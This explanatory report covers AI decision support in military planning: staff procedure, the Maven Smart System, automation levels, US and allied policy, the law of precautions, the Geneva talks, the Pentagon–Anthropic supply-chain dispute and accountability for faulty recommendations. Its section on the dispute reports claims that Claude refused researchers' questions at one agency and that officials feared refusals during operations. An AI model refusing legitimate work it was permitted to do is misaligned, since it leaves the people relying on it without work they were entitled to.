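# AI in battlefield decision support: briefing, supervising and checking machines that plan military operations

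## What decision support systems do in a headquarters, and what a briefing contains

A military decision support system is software that collects information or recommends options while a person holds the authority to decide. Headquarters have long used such software to track units and supplies. Over the past decade, the United States and some of its allies have added AI models that identify vehicles and buildings in drone video. More recently, they have added language models, the technology behind commercial chatbots, to summarize reports and propose plans. The best-known example is the Maven Smart System, which the American company Palantir builds for the US military. American officials say the system played a large part in the 2026 war with Iran, which they call Operation Epic Fury.

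When an officer takes on a task, the commander or the staff first gives a briefing on the situation, the mission and its purpose, the limits on what the officer may do, and how the task fits the wider operation. Software starts from the data that engineers have connected to it and the words that a user types. A language model can produce a fluent plan from very little of either, and the plan may still look complete. To see what it may be missing, a reader has to know how a headquarters reaches a decision and what it puts in its orders.

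### From mission to order

The U.S. Army doctrine manual *Mission Command* (2019) defines command and control as "the exercise of authority and direction by a properly designated commander" over that commander's forces. The commander makes the decisions, and a staff of officers, each responsible for a field such as intelligence, operations or logistics, gathers the information and prepares options.

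Army staffs plan using a seven-step routine called the military decision-making process. The U.S. Army's 1997 manual *Staff Organization and Operations* lists the steps as receipt of mission; mission analysis; development, analysis, comparison and approval of courses of action; and orders production. Later handbooks keep the same seven steps with small changes in wording.

Suppose a brigade is advancing on a river and orders one of its battalions to seize the bridge at a town. After receiving the mission, the battalion's staff collects maps, reports and the brigade's order, and the commander gives initial guidance. In mission analysis, the staff works out what the order requires, including unstated tasks such as clearing the bridge of explosives. It separates facts from assumptions, lists the constraints and restates the mission in a sentence. Then it develops courses of action, which are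 candidate plans such as an assault along the road or a boat crossing upstream. Officers analyze these by war-gaming, playing each plan forward against the enemy's likely replies and noting where it fails. They compare the plans that survive against criteria such as speed and expected losses, the commander approves one, and the staff writes the order. During this process, the staff also sends warning orders, which are short notices that let the companies start preparing before the plan is complete.

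Some planning steps take more effort than others. The planning handbook that The Lightning Press, a commercial publisher, sells to officers has sixteen pages on mission analysis, twelve on war-gaming and two on writing the order. Staffs also plan badly often enough that the U.S. Army published a handbook to correct problems its instructors had seen in large training exercises. That handbook, *Military Decision-Making Process*, warns against treating the process as a box to check.

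Software is now used at several of these points. During the Iran war, data scientists at US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo, built tools inside Maven that help with the early steps. One summarized incoming State Department cables that might affect the command's access to bases and airspace. Another gave the commander a digest of the previous 24 hours in about 15 seconds, a task that had taken four or five people hours. The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says* takes these figures from an interview with one official, and nobody appears to have checked them independently. The public evidence for the middle steps is older and thinner. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes a 2023 Palantir demonstration in which an analyst asks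 an assistant about battlefield conditions and gets back proposed courses of action. The scenario illustrated features that were still planned at the time. *A Framework for Adaptive Human-AI Teaming in Military Contexts* (Murray, Annett and Giordano, 2026) defines roles for commander, staff and machine at every stage of the process.

### The five paragraphs

The process ends with an operation order. The US Army writes its orders in a standard five-paragraph format so that a tired reader knows where to find each piece of information.

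| Paragraph | What goes in it | For the battalion at the bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Situation | Enemy and friendly forces, terrain, weather, civilians | An enemy company holds the east bank; most residents are still in the town |
| Mission | Who, what, when, where and why | The battalion seizes the bridge by 0600 so that the brigade can cross |
| Execution | Commander's intent, the concept of the operation, tasks for each unit, coordinating instructions | A Company attacks along the road; no artillery fire on the bridge itself |
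| Sustainment | Supply, transport, maintenance, medical care | Fuel and an aid station two kilometers west |
| Command and signal | Where the commander will be, who takes over if the commander falls, radio channels and code words | The commander moves with A Company; the second-in-command stays at the command post |

Rules of engagement, the orders stating when, where and against whom force may be used, usually go under execution or in an annex.

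Execution opens with the commander's intent, a short statement of the operation's purpose and the end state the commander wants, sometimes with a few key tasks. The U.S. Army wants the commander to write it personally, deliver it face to face where possible, and keep it to a brief paragraph that soldiers two levels down can remember. The British field marshal William Slim, whom the manual quotes, wrote only this part of his orders himself and left the rest to others. The purpose in the intent is broader than the "why" in the mission sentence. In the bridge example, it might be to get the brigade's tanks onto the east bank before enemy reserves arrive from the north. If the enemy blows the bridge at 0530, the mission can no longer be carried out, but a captain who knows the intent will start looking for a ford.

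That captain is practicing mission command, the Army's name for an approach in which subordinates make decisions within the commander's intent. The idea goes back to the nineteenth-century Prussian army, whose reformers had noticed that officers in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff did. The commander specifies the result and lets the subordinate choose the method. When the plan no longer fits the situation, the subordinate has a duty to depart from it, provided that doing so serves the higher commander's intent and the benefit outweighs the risk of disrupting the coordination of the wider operation. The subordinate should consult the commander first if time allows. Commanders also keep tighter control over tasks that need exact timing, such as the landing phase of an air assault, and looser control over tasks that leave room for initiative, such as a pursuit.

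The manual's model is a pair of letters from the American Civil War. In April 1864 Ulysses Grant told William Sherman to break up General Johnston's army and damage the enemy's war resources as far inland as he could reach. Grant left the plan of campaign to Sherman but asked to see it. Sherman sent his plan within a week and added that he would keep Johnston too busy to send troops against Grant or the Union general Nathaniel Banks. He appears to have inferred the need for this from Grant's remark that all parts of the army were to work together. Soldiers today would call Sherman's reply a backbrief, in which a subordinate restates the order and explains how he or she will carry it out, so that misunderstandings surface early.

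### What a trained subordinate adds

Sherman could understand so much from a letter because he already knew the war, the enemy and Grant. Army doctrine relies on such shared knowledge. The U.S. Army instructs its officers that an order should never repeat standing procedures or anything the force commonly understands. Every good order therefore deliberately leaves out what its readers already know.

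Part of the rest is doctrine. An American officer knows that "seize" and "secure" name different tasks, and what each requires. Part is shared experience. The battalion has practiced river crossings together, its companies follow the same written procedures, and its captains know which risks this commander accepts and which anger him. Part is knowledge of the campaign. The captain already knows that the brigade lost most of its bridging equipment last week, and that the government hopes to win over the people of this province. Psychologists who study teams use the term "shared mental models" for the common understanding that lets members anticipate each other's needs. *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models*, a chapter by a committee of the National Academies, the American scientific advisory body, treats such models as a strong influence on military teams' performance.

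The Army has released much of its doctrine to the public, so a language model trained on web text has probably learned a good deal of it and may define terms such as "seize" more exactly than a lieutenant can. But someone has to give the model information about a battalion's procedures, last week's losses and the commander's temper.

### The Maven Smart System

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because it was collecting more drone video than its analysts could watch. Google worked on it at first but withdrew in 2018 after employees protested, and Palantir took over as the main industry partner. "Maven" still refers to a family of projects, including the image-recognition models. The Maven Smart System is the platform where people view and use the results.

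By 2024 the version of the platform at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources, according to reporting by the journalist Katrina Manson that CSIS cites. The platform can take in drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and documents, and it places them on one map with the positions of friendly forces and information about civilians. Before this, analysts walked between terminals and compared printouts.

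In a targeting task, an image model marks a possible target with a yellow box, and an analyst reviews the label. A few clicks add the detection to a workflow, and the software then proposes and ranks aircraft or other weapons that could strike it. The user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel, selects one, orders the strike and watches the effect through the same sensors. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) recounts a public demonstration in which Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said this was done "all from one system." The task is narrower and quicker than the seven-step process, and it runs under an order that a staff has already written. Time to strike, distance and fuel help the user decide whether a strike is feasible, but the user must also judge whether it serves the commander's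 intent.

Language models came later. They run through a Palantir layer called the Artificial Intelligence Platform, and the tools CSIS lists let users ask questions about documents they have uploaded, work with assistants that hold an organization's own information, and build new functions without writing code. A former technical chief of Maven told Manson that the models also find patterns across thousands of image detections, help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop possible courses of action. The model was at first Anthropic's Claude. In 2026 Anthropic refused to drop its contract terms against mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon then labeled the company a supply chain risk, and President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude within six months. DefenseScoop later reported that the department was poised to move all its classified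 AI work off Anthropic by October. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have agreements to supply classified networks, but CSIS found it unclear which of their models, if any, would appear in Maven. Staff officers who had learned to watch for certain habits in the old model will need to learn the habits of its replacement.

Most of the evidence for Maven's value concerns speed. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of about 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Stanley said Maven helped American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days in the Iran war, or about 340 a day. CSIS adds that the system can speed up decisions without loss of rigor or judgment, but gives no error rates to support this. Counts of targets struck cannot settle the question either, because they include any wrong targets.

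The number of users has grown just as fast, from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 by September, a Pentagon official told a conference, according to Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. Stanley counts "six, eight, ten" older systems that Maven has replaced, according to Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*. An agreement of 1 October opened Maven to every command in the Marine Corps, including the reserves. Marines now file their situation reports through a Maven application, according to Terrill (2026), in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, so the platform's picture of friendly forces depends partly on what they enter. NATO bought the system for its European military headquarters in 2025 and declared it fully ready in June 2026. Germany and France have not adopted it for their own forces, amid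 worries about depending on an American company, according to TVN24's *Obawy o system NATO. Producent zapewnia*, a Polish report that draws partly on Reuters. The U.S. Army's *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training* describes plans for a standardized eight-hour course for operators.

On 9 March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the department to make Maven a program of record, meaning an acquisition program with its own line in the budget, by the end of September. The memo ordered the change but did not itself make it, though people often date the change to March. On 22 September Harper was still describing the move as a directive. The status matters to users. Feinberg wrote that it would bring rigorous testing standards and clear lines of accountability. Emelia Probasco, a former naval officer at Georgetown University, said in DefenseScoop's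 *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026) that the services tend not to organize training and maintenance for a system until it has that status.

### Teams and loops

Human-machine teaming means dividing a task between people and a machine so that each depends on the other's work. Decision support is one form of it. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argues that the word "team" misleads users about what the software can do, and he prefers "supertools". The National Academies committee kept the word, arguing that people and capable software depend on each other and need to coordinate, but it rejected any suggestion that the two are equal in responsibility or authority. The Army similarly holds that a commander can delegate authority to human subordinates but never responsibility.

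Another set of terms describes a person's role when a machine is about to act. Suppose software has picked out a truck as a target. With a human in the loop, nothing happens until an officer approves the strike. With a human on the loop, the strike goes ahead unless an officer stops it, so a distracted officer in effect consents. With the human out of the loop, the software selects and strikes the target, and nobody is in a position to approve or stop that particular attack.

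These labels describe a person's position, not what the person knows. An officer with ten seconds and no view of the evidence is still in the loop. The National Academies committee reports that a NATO working group therefore set further conditions for meaningful control: freedom to choose, the ability to change what the system does, time to do so, enough understanding of the situation, and the ability to predict the system's behavior. American policy on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This does not have to mean control in real time, because a commander can exercise that judgment beforehand by deciding where, when and why to use the weapon.

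### Three things an unbriefed machine can lack

A plan can be sound in every other respect but rely on outdated facts. For example, the software may plan to shell a building beside the bridge that its map shows as a warehouse, though the town has turned it into a clinic since the last survey. The strike on a school in Minab, Iran, is an example of this problem.

A briefing states the purpose and limits of the task. Suppose a user asks for the quickest way to stop the enemy from using a bridge that the user's own brigade needs to cross. If the briefing doesn't mention the crossing, the software may propose destroying the bridge, which would meet the request but ruin the operation.

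*The wider strategic context.* The software recommends the boat crossing upstream, where the enemy is weakest. The site lies within artillery range of a neutral country whose government is deciding this week whether to let supply flights through. The battalion's order doesn't mention that government because every officer in the brigade has been following the story.

It is useful to distinguish current facts, the purpose and limits of an order, and strategic context, because gaps in each have different remedies. More sensors and fresher reports supply current facts, and most of Maven's 179 data sources seem to serve that end. Sensors can't detect why the brigade wants the bridge, so someone has to write that down, along with what the battalion must not do. The five paragraphs of an operations order can serve as a checklist for this. Strategic context is the hardest to supply, because it sits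 in diplomatic traffic, in conversations between senior people and in what everyone takes for granted. Transportation Command's tool for reading State Department cables is an attempt to supply some of it. Human subordinates often lack this information too, but an officer trained on the five paragraphs can see when one of them is blank.

The harm from a gap in the machine's briefing depends on whether the machine recommends or acts. If the software recommends destroying the bridge, a major who was briefed can reject the recommendation. This safeguard works only if the major checks carefully, and people tend to accept a machine's output and miss what it has not flagged, which researchers call automation bias. A recommendation also shapes the choice before anyone approves it, because the officer compares the options on the screen and may never think of one that is missing.

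In public accounts, Maven makes recommendations, and a person checks the detection, picks the weapon and orders the strike. A former senior defense official told DefenseScoop that the thing to watch is whether the Pentagon turns a platform for sharing a picture of the battlefield into one for command and control, where targeting is done directly on the platform and proposed targets are not handed to people for review. The official called the two kinds of platform "fundamentally different things". Software with the authority to launch would have destroyed the bridge before the major read the plan.

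## Deciding what the machine may do, and under which rules

The major could reject the plan to destroy the bridge because someone had decided earlier that the software would only recommend. Commanders and the officials who buy their equipment often make that decision long before anyone uses the system. Most military software does several jobs with different degrees of independence, so asking whether a system is "autonomous" doesn't help much with the decision.

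### Four stages, each automated to its own degree

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offers a better way to frame the question. It divides a task into four stages: gathering information, analyzing it, choosing what to do, and doing it. A designer can choose separately how much to automate each stage, from slightly to almost completely.

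For the choosing stage, they used a ten-level scale that Sheridan and William Verplank had drawn up in the 1970s. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At levels 2 to 4 it offers all the options, then a few, then one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if a person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to object before it acts. From level 7 upward it acts first, and at each higher level it tells people less about it afterward. The familiar labels "in the loop" and "on the loop" describe an officer's role only at levels 5 and 6 respectively.

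Here is roughly where four kinds of system would sit. A software update can move any of them.

| System | Gathering | Analyzing | Choosing | Acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map display | High: collects position reports and sensor feeds continuously | Low: merges duplicate reports | None | None |
| Target list | High | High: labels objects and scores them | Middle: puts a few candidates at the top | None: a person orders the strike |
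| Plan generator | Low to middle: uses connected data and whatever the user types | Middle: summarizes the situation | Middle: offers a few courses of action, or one | None, unless it also sends the order |
| Air-defense battery in automatic mode | High | High: classifies an incoming object as hostile | High | High: fires unless the crew stops it |

The target list is the hardest to classify. An officer with forty candidates and time to examine five will examine the top five, so the ranking determines much of the choice, even though the list's makers can call it analysis because it only sorts detections. *AI Decision Support Systems*, from the Washington think tank IAPS, objects on this ground to the presumption that decision support leaves human judgment intact. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the Middle East, wrote in March 2026 that "Humans will always make final decisions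 on what to shoot" (quoted in Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, *Beyond Targeting*, 2026). His assurance covers the final decision but not how the five candidates reached the top of the list.

Analysis can also set off an action that people approved hours earlier. An essay in E-International Relations (2022), an online publication, uses the example of a "decision point", a moment planners identify in advance when the commander will have to choose. They also write down which events call for which course of action. Suppose the brigade has agreed that if enemy reserves pass a crossroads north of the town, the battalion will give up the bridge and move to the ford. Software that watches the crossroads only analyzes, but if it mistakes a line of refugee buses for the reserves, the battalion may move, because the officers made that choice the night before.

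Parasuraman and colleagues judge a design first by its effect on the people who work with it: their workload, their grasp of the situation, whether they grow complacent and whether their skills decay. Reliability and the consequences of errors come second. For risky tasks, they accepted a high degree of automation for gathering and analysing information, provided the machine was reliable, but advised less for choosing what to do. That advice applies fairly well to a headquarters, but the order of the criteria is better suited to cockpits and control rooms, where the operators usually share the danger. For a strike, the consequences of an error ought to come first, because they can fall on people in a building beside a targeted bridge, who have no part in the design and may never learn that a machine ranked the target.

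### Four properties of the task

A staff officer rarely designs the software but does decide what to use it for. Four properties of the task help with that decision.

One consideration is whether the action can be reversed. Staff can correct a wrong summary but can't undo a wrong strike. Many military actions can be reversed up to a certain moment. A pilot can turn back until the weapon leaves the aircraft, and a company can halt until it makes contact with the enemy. If a person is going to approve only one step, it should be the last one before the action becomes irreversible.

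The time available also matters. When a missile will arrive in twenty seconds, a person who has to approve the shot will either delay it too long or approve it by reflex. In air defense the enemy sets the deadline, but in a bombing campaign an air force largely sets its own and can slow down if its officers need more time to check.

The officer should also ask whether a person can verify the output independently in the time available. A clerk can check a fuel calculation by hand. If the machine forecasts that the enemy will withdraw on Thursday, an analyst can check the reports the forecast is based on, but nobody can confirm the forecast itself before Thursday.

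Finally, the necessary information has to exist in digital form where the software can reach it. Only the liaison officer who visited a building may know its new use, and only two people may know about a promise made to a provincial governor. If the software has no place to store such a fact, it won't warn users that the fact is missing.

There is little reason to make people approve every instance of an action that is reversible and easy to check. If an action is irreversible and there is time, a person should choose. If there is no time, the commander has to exercise judgment beforehand by restricting the area, the hours and the kinds of object the weapon may engage, and by saying who can switch it off. These are rules of thumb that nobody seems to have tested as a scoring system, and adding up points would give an officer a false sense of precision.

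They also describe only the task, and a suitable task can still be given to an unsuitable system. *AI for Military Decision-Making*, a paper from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, advises commanders to consider the system's scope, the quality of its data and the way people interact with it. The battalion at the river would ask whether a model that learned to spot vehicles in desert video has ever worked in a wet valley with trees, how old the building survey is, and whether the operator can tell a confirmed sighting from a guess when both appear as the same yellow box. CSET also recommends that units appoint a responsible AI officer, following the example of existing safety programs, to spread knowledge of the systems and report mishaps upward. The operator could tell this officer about the ambiguous yellow boxes.

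### A fuel schedule and a strike

A brigade wants to move its tanks across a river tomorrow. Software reads each unit's fuel reports, forecasts consumption and proposes a schedule for the tanker trucks. A planner can cancel a delivery until the trucks leave, and can usually turn them around by radio after that. The staff has hours to review the schedule. A sergeant can check it by calling two companies and comparing their fuel gauge readings with the figures on the screen. Most of the information is digital, but only the supply section knows that one company always under-reports its fuel because its commander likes to keep a reserve.

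On these facts, the software can gather and analyze with little supervision, and it can book routine deliveries up to a limit that the logistics officer sets. A person should still approve any convoy that must drive within range of enemy artillery, because drivers can die. A person should also approve any large stockpile near the river, because an enemy who sees fuel piling up opposite the town will guess where the brigade intends to cross. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco call the role of AI in military decisions beyond targeting "untapped". If the four properties are a fair guide, much of that work is also the safer place to start.

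Suppose the software reports a rocket launcher next to a building by the bridge and proposes a strike, which nobody could undo. Officers distinguish deliberate targeting, in which a staff nominates and vets a target ahead of time, from dynamic targeting, in which the target turns up during the operation. Jack Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said on a 2026 Council on Foreign Relations panel, *AI, Drones, and the Iran War*, that the process for a dynamic target can take less than ten minutes. A three-star commander usually decides whether to strike a target that others have nominated.

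In those minutes an analyst can confirm the launcher from the overhead video, but not that the building is still a warehouse. For that, someone has to ask a person who would know or rely on a list of protected sites that may be out of date. Whether the strike is worth the expected harm depends on what the launcher threatens and what the commander wants from the town afterward, and the software is unlikely to have either in usable form.

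So the software may find the launcher and work out which aircraft could reach it, and a person should choose the target and order the strike. The software could safely have one power of its own, which is the power to pause. If a new report marks the building as a clinic, an automatic hold costs a few minutes and an officer can lift it. (The same rule would be a bad one for a battery facing incoming missiles, where a needless hold can kill the crew.)

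### American policy

At a panel more than three months into the Iran war, Shanahan named Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, as the governing American policy and said that nothing in it prohibits AI-enabled lethal autonomous weapons. A weapon that selects its own targets, rather than flying to a coordinate a planner has chosen, must pass two senior reviews at the Pentagon, one before design and one before fielding. The 2023 version exempts some weapons from these reviews, including operator-supervised batteries that defend bases and ships against sudden or massed attack. An air-defense battery in automatic mode can therefore rank near the top of the ten-level scale without needing senior review.

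The drafters kept the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" loose so that what counts as appropriate could vary with the weapon and situation, according to a 2021 Congressional Research Service report cited by E-International Relations. Shanahan added that people often confuse the phrase with "meaningful human control", the term common in international debate, though a commander who exercised judgment beforehand may have no control an hour later.

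The directive mostly does not cover decision support. It governs weapon systems, including the parts of a weapon that track objects and point them out to an operator. A platform that recommends a target to a person, who then sends a separate aircraft, is not a weapon that selects and engages targets. The general principle about human judgment could still guide a commander, and a lawyer might argue that a weapon whose operator simply accepts a target list falls short of it. But the two senior reviews, the directive's main means of enforcement, do not apply to the list. Oddly, they would cover a drone that picks one truck for itself but not software that proposes a thousand trucks to a tired staff.

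The January 2026 AI strategy, a memorandum from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, aims to make the department an "AI-first" force. It calls for the newest commercial models to reach users within 30 days of public release. One of its lead projects is to build AI agents for battle management and decision support, from campaign planning to the strike. Hegseth wrote that moving too slowly was a bigger risk than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that doesn't quite do what its users intend. That month he also told the department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts, according to *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the news site Bot Mutiny's summary of a court opinion. Thirty days leaves little time to find out where a new model fails, so more of the burden of setting limits falls on the units that use it.

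*Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) reports that Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command in September 2026 to oversee the deployment of drones and AI. If the command takes charge of both the weapons and the software that feeds them targets, it could close the gap in the directive by reviewing the two together, but nothing public shows that it will. Some senior officers want more care, including Admiral Frank Bradley, head of Special Operations Command, who warned that troops "have to be very careful" about how they use AI in delivering lethal force (National Herald, *Pentagon's AI push faces caution from military leaders over battlefield use*).

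### The duty to take precautions

The law of armed conflict applies whether or not a policy covers the software. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, places duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, and choose means and methods of attack that avoid or at least minimize harm to civilians. They must refrain from an attack if they expect civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. The attack must be cancelled or suspended if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian. Civilians must get an effective warning beforehand unless circumstances do not permit it.

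The United States signed the Protocol but never ratified it, though it accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which acts as guardian of this law, regards the core of Article 57 as customary law that binds every state. Britain is a party, and declared when it joined that "feasible" means practicable or practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including military circumstances.

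Software can make it more or less "feasible" to verify a target. If the staff at the bridge can compare the warehouse with last week's imagery in thirty seconds, a job that used to take an analyst half a day, an officer who skips the comparison will find it harder to claim that he or she did everything feasible. But software also produces more targets, so each one gets less attention. A commander has a good plea that there was no time to verify when the enemy caused the hurry. When the headquarters chose to strike hundreds of targets a day, the better view seems to be that the commander chose a method of attack, and Article 57 covers that choice too. Armed forces would probably resist this reading, because speed can protect soldiers and shorten a battle.

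The test of excessive harm, which weighs expected civilian harm against military advantage, limits what anyone should hand over to a machine. Software can estimate how many people are in a building at noon, but the military advantage depends on the purpose of the operation. Destroying a launcher that threatens the brigade's only crossing brings a greater advantage than destroying the same launcher in a retreating column. A machine without the briefing may well produce a number, but it can't make this comparison.

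### Britain, NATO and China

British policy covers more than the American directive. A 2022 policy statement from the Ministry of Defence requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, and it accepts that this can mean setting a weapon's limits in advance as well as supervising it live. In 2024 a ministry directive, JSP 936, extended the requirements to AI across the armed forces, including decision support, and told organizations to name senior officers who answer for its responsible use. A named British officer would therefore be responsible for the target list that escapes review under the American directive.

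NATO's members agreed on six principles for using AI in 2021. They commit the allies to lawfulness, clear human responsibility, systems that people can understand and trace, reliability, bias mitigation, and "governability", which includes the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The principles cover decision support, but each member decides how to apply them. Officers in a multinational headquarters may therefore use the same platform under different national rules.

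China has said since 2018 that it favors a ban on fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it defines them narrowly. A weapon would have to operate without human intervention through the whole process, be impossible to stop once started, strike indiscriminately and evolve by learning on its own. Few armed forces would want a weapon that meets all four conditions, so the ban would restrict China little. In later papers China also called for human control over military AI in general. It went further on nuclear weapons. Keating recalls a 2024 joint statement in which China and the United States said that AI should have no authority to launch them.

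### The talks in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties make decisions by consensus. According to *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026), an explainer from the Turkish outlet Anews, a group of government experts had agreed on elements of a possible instrument before the review conference of November 2026 but left open whether it would be binding.

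The conference ended in the early hours of 21 November. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument, and about 100 states wanted binding rules fairly soon. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach, as Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports, drawing on Reuters. The compromise gives the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding.

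Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and stressed that a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate one, and pointed to a resolution that 163 states had supported in a General Assembly committee the month before. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports both reactions. Both are reasonable, because agreeing to write an instrument goes beyond another round of discussion, but any single state can still block the result in 2028.

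The outcome changes nothing yet for a staff officer. It may never change much for decision support, because the talks concern weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention. They don't cover a system that lists targets for a person to approve with a click. In December 2024 the General Assembly adopted a broader resolution on military AI, which affirmed that international law applies to it but created no new restrictions.

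### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A supplier can also limit what a machine may do, and the dispute over Claude began with such limits. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but kept its prohibitions on "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". These conflicted with the "any lawful use" clause. On 24 February Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave the company three days to accept the clause. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude posed a supply chain risk, and three days later the department's chief information officer ordered it removed within 180 days, as Bot Mutiny recounts. The Pentagon also ended a $200 million contract with the company.

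Under Directive 3000.09, an autonomous weapon that passes both senior reviews can be lawful and within policy. The Pentagon's clause would allow Claude in such a weapon, but Anthropic's terms would not.

The Pentagon argues that the law and its own policies should determine how it fights, and that no company should be able to veto a lawful operation. Officials feared that Claude might refuse to work, or that Anthropic might change it, while troops depended on it. Under Secretary Emil Michael cited an episode in which an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive operation abroad. Press reports linked the episode to the January capture of Venezuela's president, and Anthropic suggested that the exchange was a misunderstanding. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's analysis,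 reports that the government also showed Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues from outside government that a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses leaves the armed forces unsure whether they can rely on a tool they need.

Amodei had argued in February that current models were not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons. In court, Anthropic argued that it had stated its limits openly in a contract, that it had no back door or remote "kill switch", and that Congress wrote the supply chain laws to stop saboteurs. It called the designation a punishment for its public stance on AI. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, a law firm critical of the government's position, adds that the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate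 the model after delivery, and that Anthropic later fixed the refusals.

The courts have split, mainly because the Pentagon relied on two statutes. One, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a system. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California temporarily blocked the designation under that law in March, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic outright. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) described the government's record as "slim" and found that officials had retaliated against the company for its speech. Her permanent injunction still stands, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026).

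The other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. In April, the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation under this statute during an active war, as MeriTalk reported. On 25 September, the court upheld it by two votes to one. The majority held that the statute does not require bad motives. Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training, and the department cannot keep using an old version indefinitely. On speech, the majority found that the Pentagon had acted because of the refused contract term. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" appears in a list of hostile acts and that Congress never meant it to cover a contractor's honest enforcement of its terms.

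Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Full courts seldom agree to rehear a case, but Morse (2026) thinks this court likely will. It has reversed three panel rulings that favored the executive since 2018, according to his article *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* By late November the court had not announced a decision, and the exclusion from Pentagon contracts remained in force.

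The judges considered whether the department may shut out a supplier. They did not need to decide whether a language model is fit to choose targets, and looser terms do not make a replacement model more capable. Any user has reason to share the Pentagon's worry about refusals, however, because every commercial model declines some requests. A staff should use an exercise to find out which requests its model declines, well before it needs an answer during an attack.

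### Who answers for a faulty recommendation

Suppose software recommends a strike on a building labelled as a warehouse, an analyst confirms the label, and an officer approves the strike. The building turns out to be a clinic. Who is legally responsible?

The state is responsible for what its armed forces do, and it can't shift the blame for a violation onto its software or supplier. If the staff failed to take feasible precautions, the state has broken the law and owes reparation. If everyone did what was feasible and the error was honest, there may be no violation, and any payment to the families is voluntary.

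The officer who approved the strike is one of "those who decide", and the machine's recommendation doesn't remove the duty to verify. Courts judge the officer on the information reasonably available at the time. Personal guilt for a war crime generally requires intent or knowledge, though some tribunals have accepted recklessness. An officer who approved targets without looking, knowing that the list often contained errors, would risk conviction, but one who checked properly and relied on a record that was wrong would not. Military law can punish carelessness that falls between these two cases as dereliction of duty, even when it is not a war crime.

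Superiors are responsible for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. This rule fits software badly because software commits no crimes, but a commander who sets a pace too fast for anyone to verify anything also plans attacks, and has duties in that role. Manufacturers are harder to hold liable. American courts shield military contractors from many lawsuits over design when the government approved the specifications and the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew of.

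Zampaglione, Sanchez and Castro (2026), in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*, warn that handing value judgments to AI could open an "accountability gap" in which legal and moral responsibility diverge. They argue that autonomous weapons cannot provide adequate accountability, because it makes no sense to hold a machine responsible. The premise is true, but the conclusion doesn't follow for decision support if the law can still hold accountable the people who bought the machine, set its limits, fed it data and approved its output.

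A narrower gap is older than AI. In October 2015 the crew of an American gunship mistook a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for a building that the Taliban had seized. They destroyed it and killed 42 people. No AI chose the target. Military investigators found that some of those involved had violated the law of armed conflict, but concluded that it was not a war crime because nobody had meant to hit a hospital. Sixteen people received administrative punishments and none faced criminal charges. Many victims will see a gap when the criminal law excuses an honest mistake, whether or not a machine produced it.

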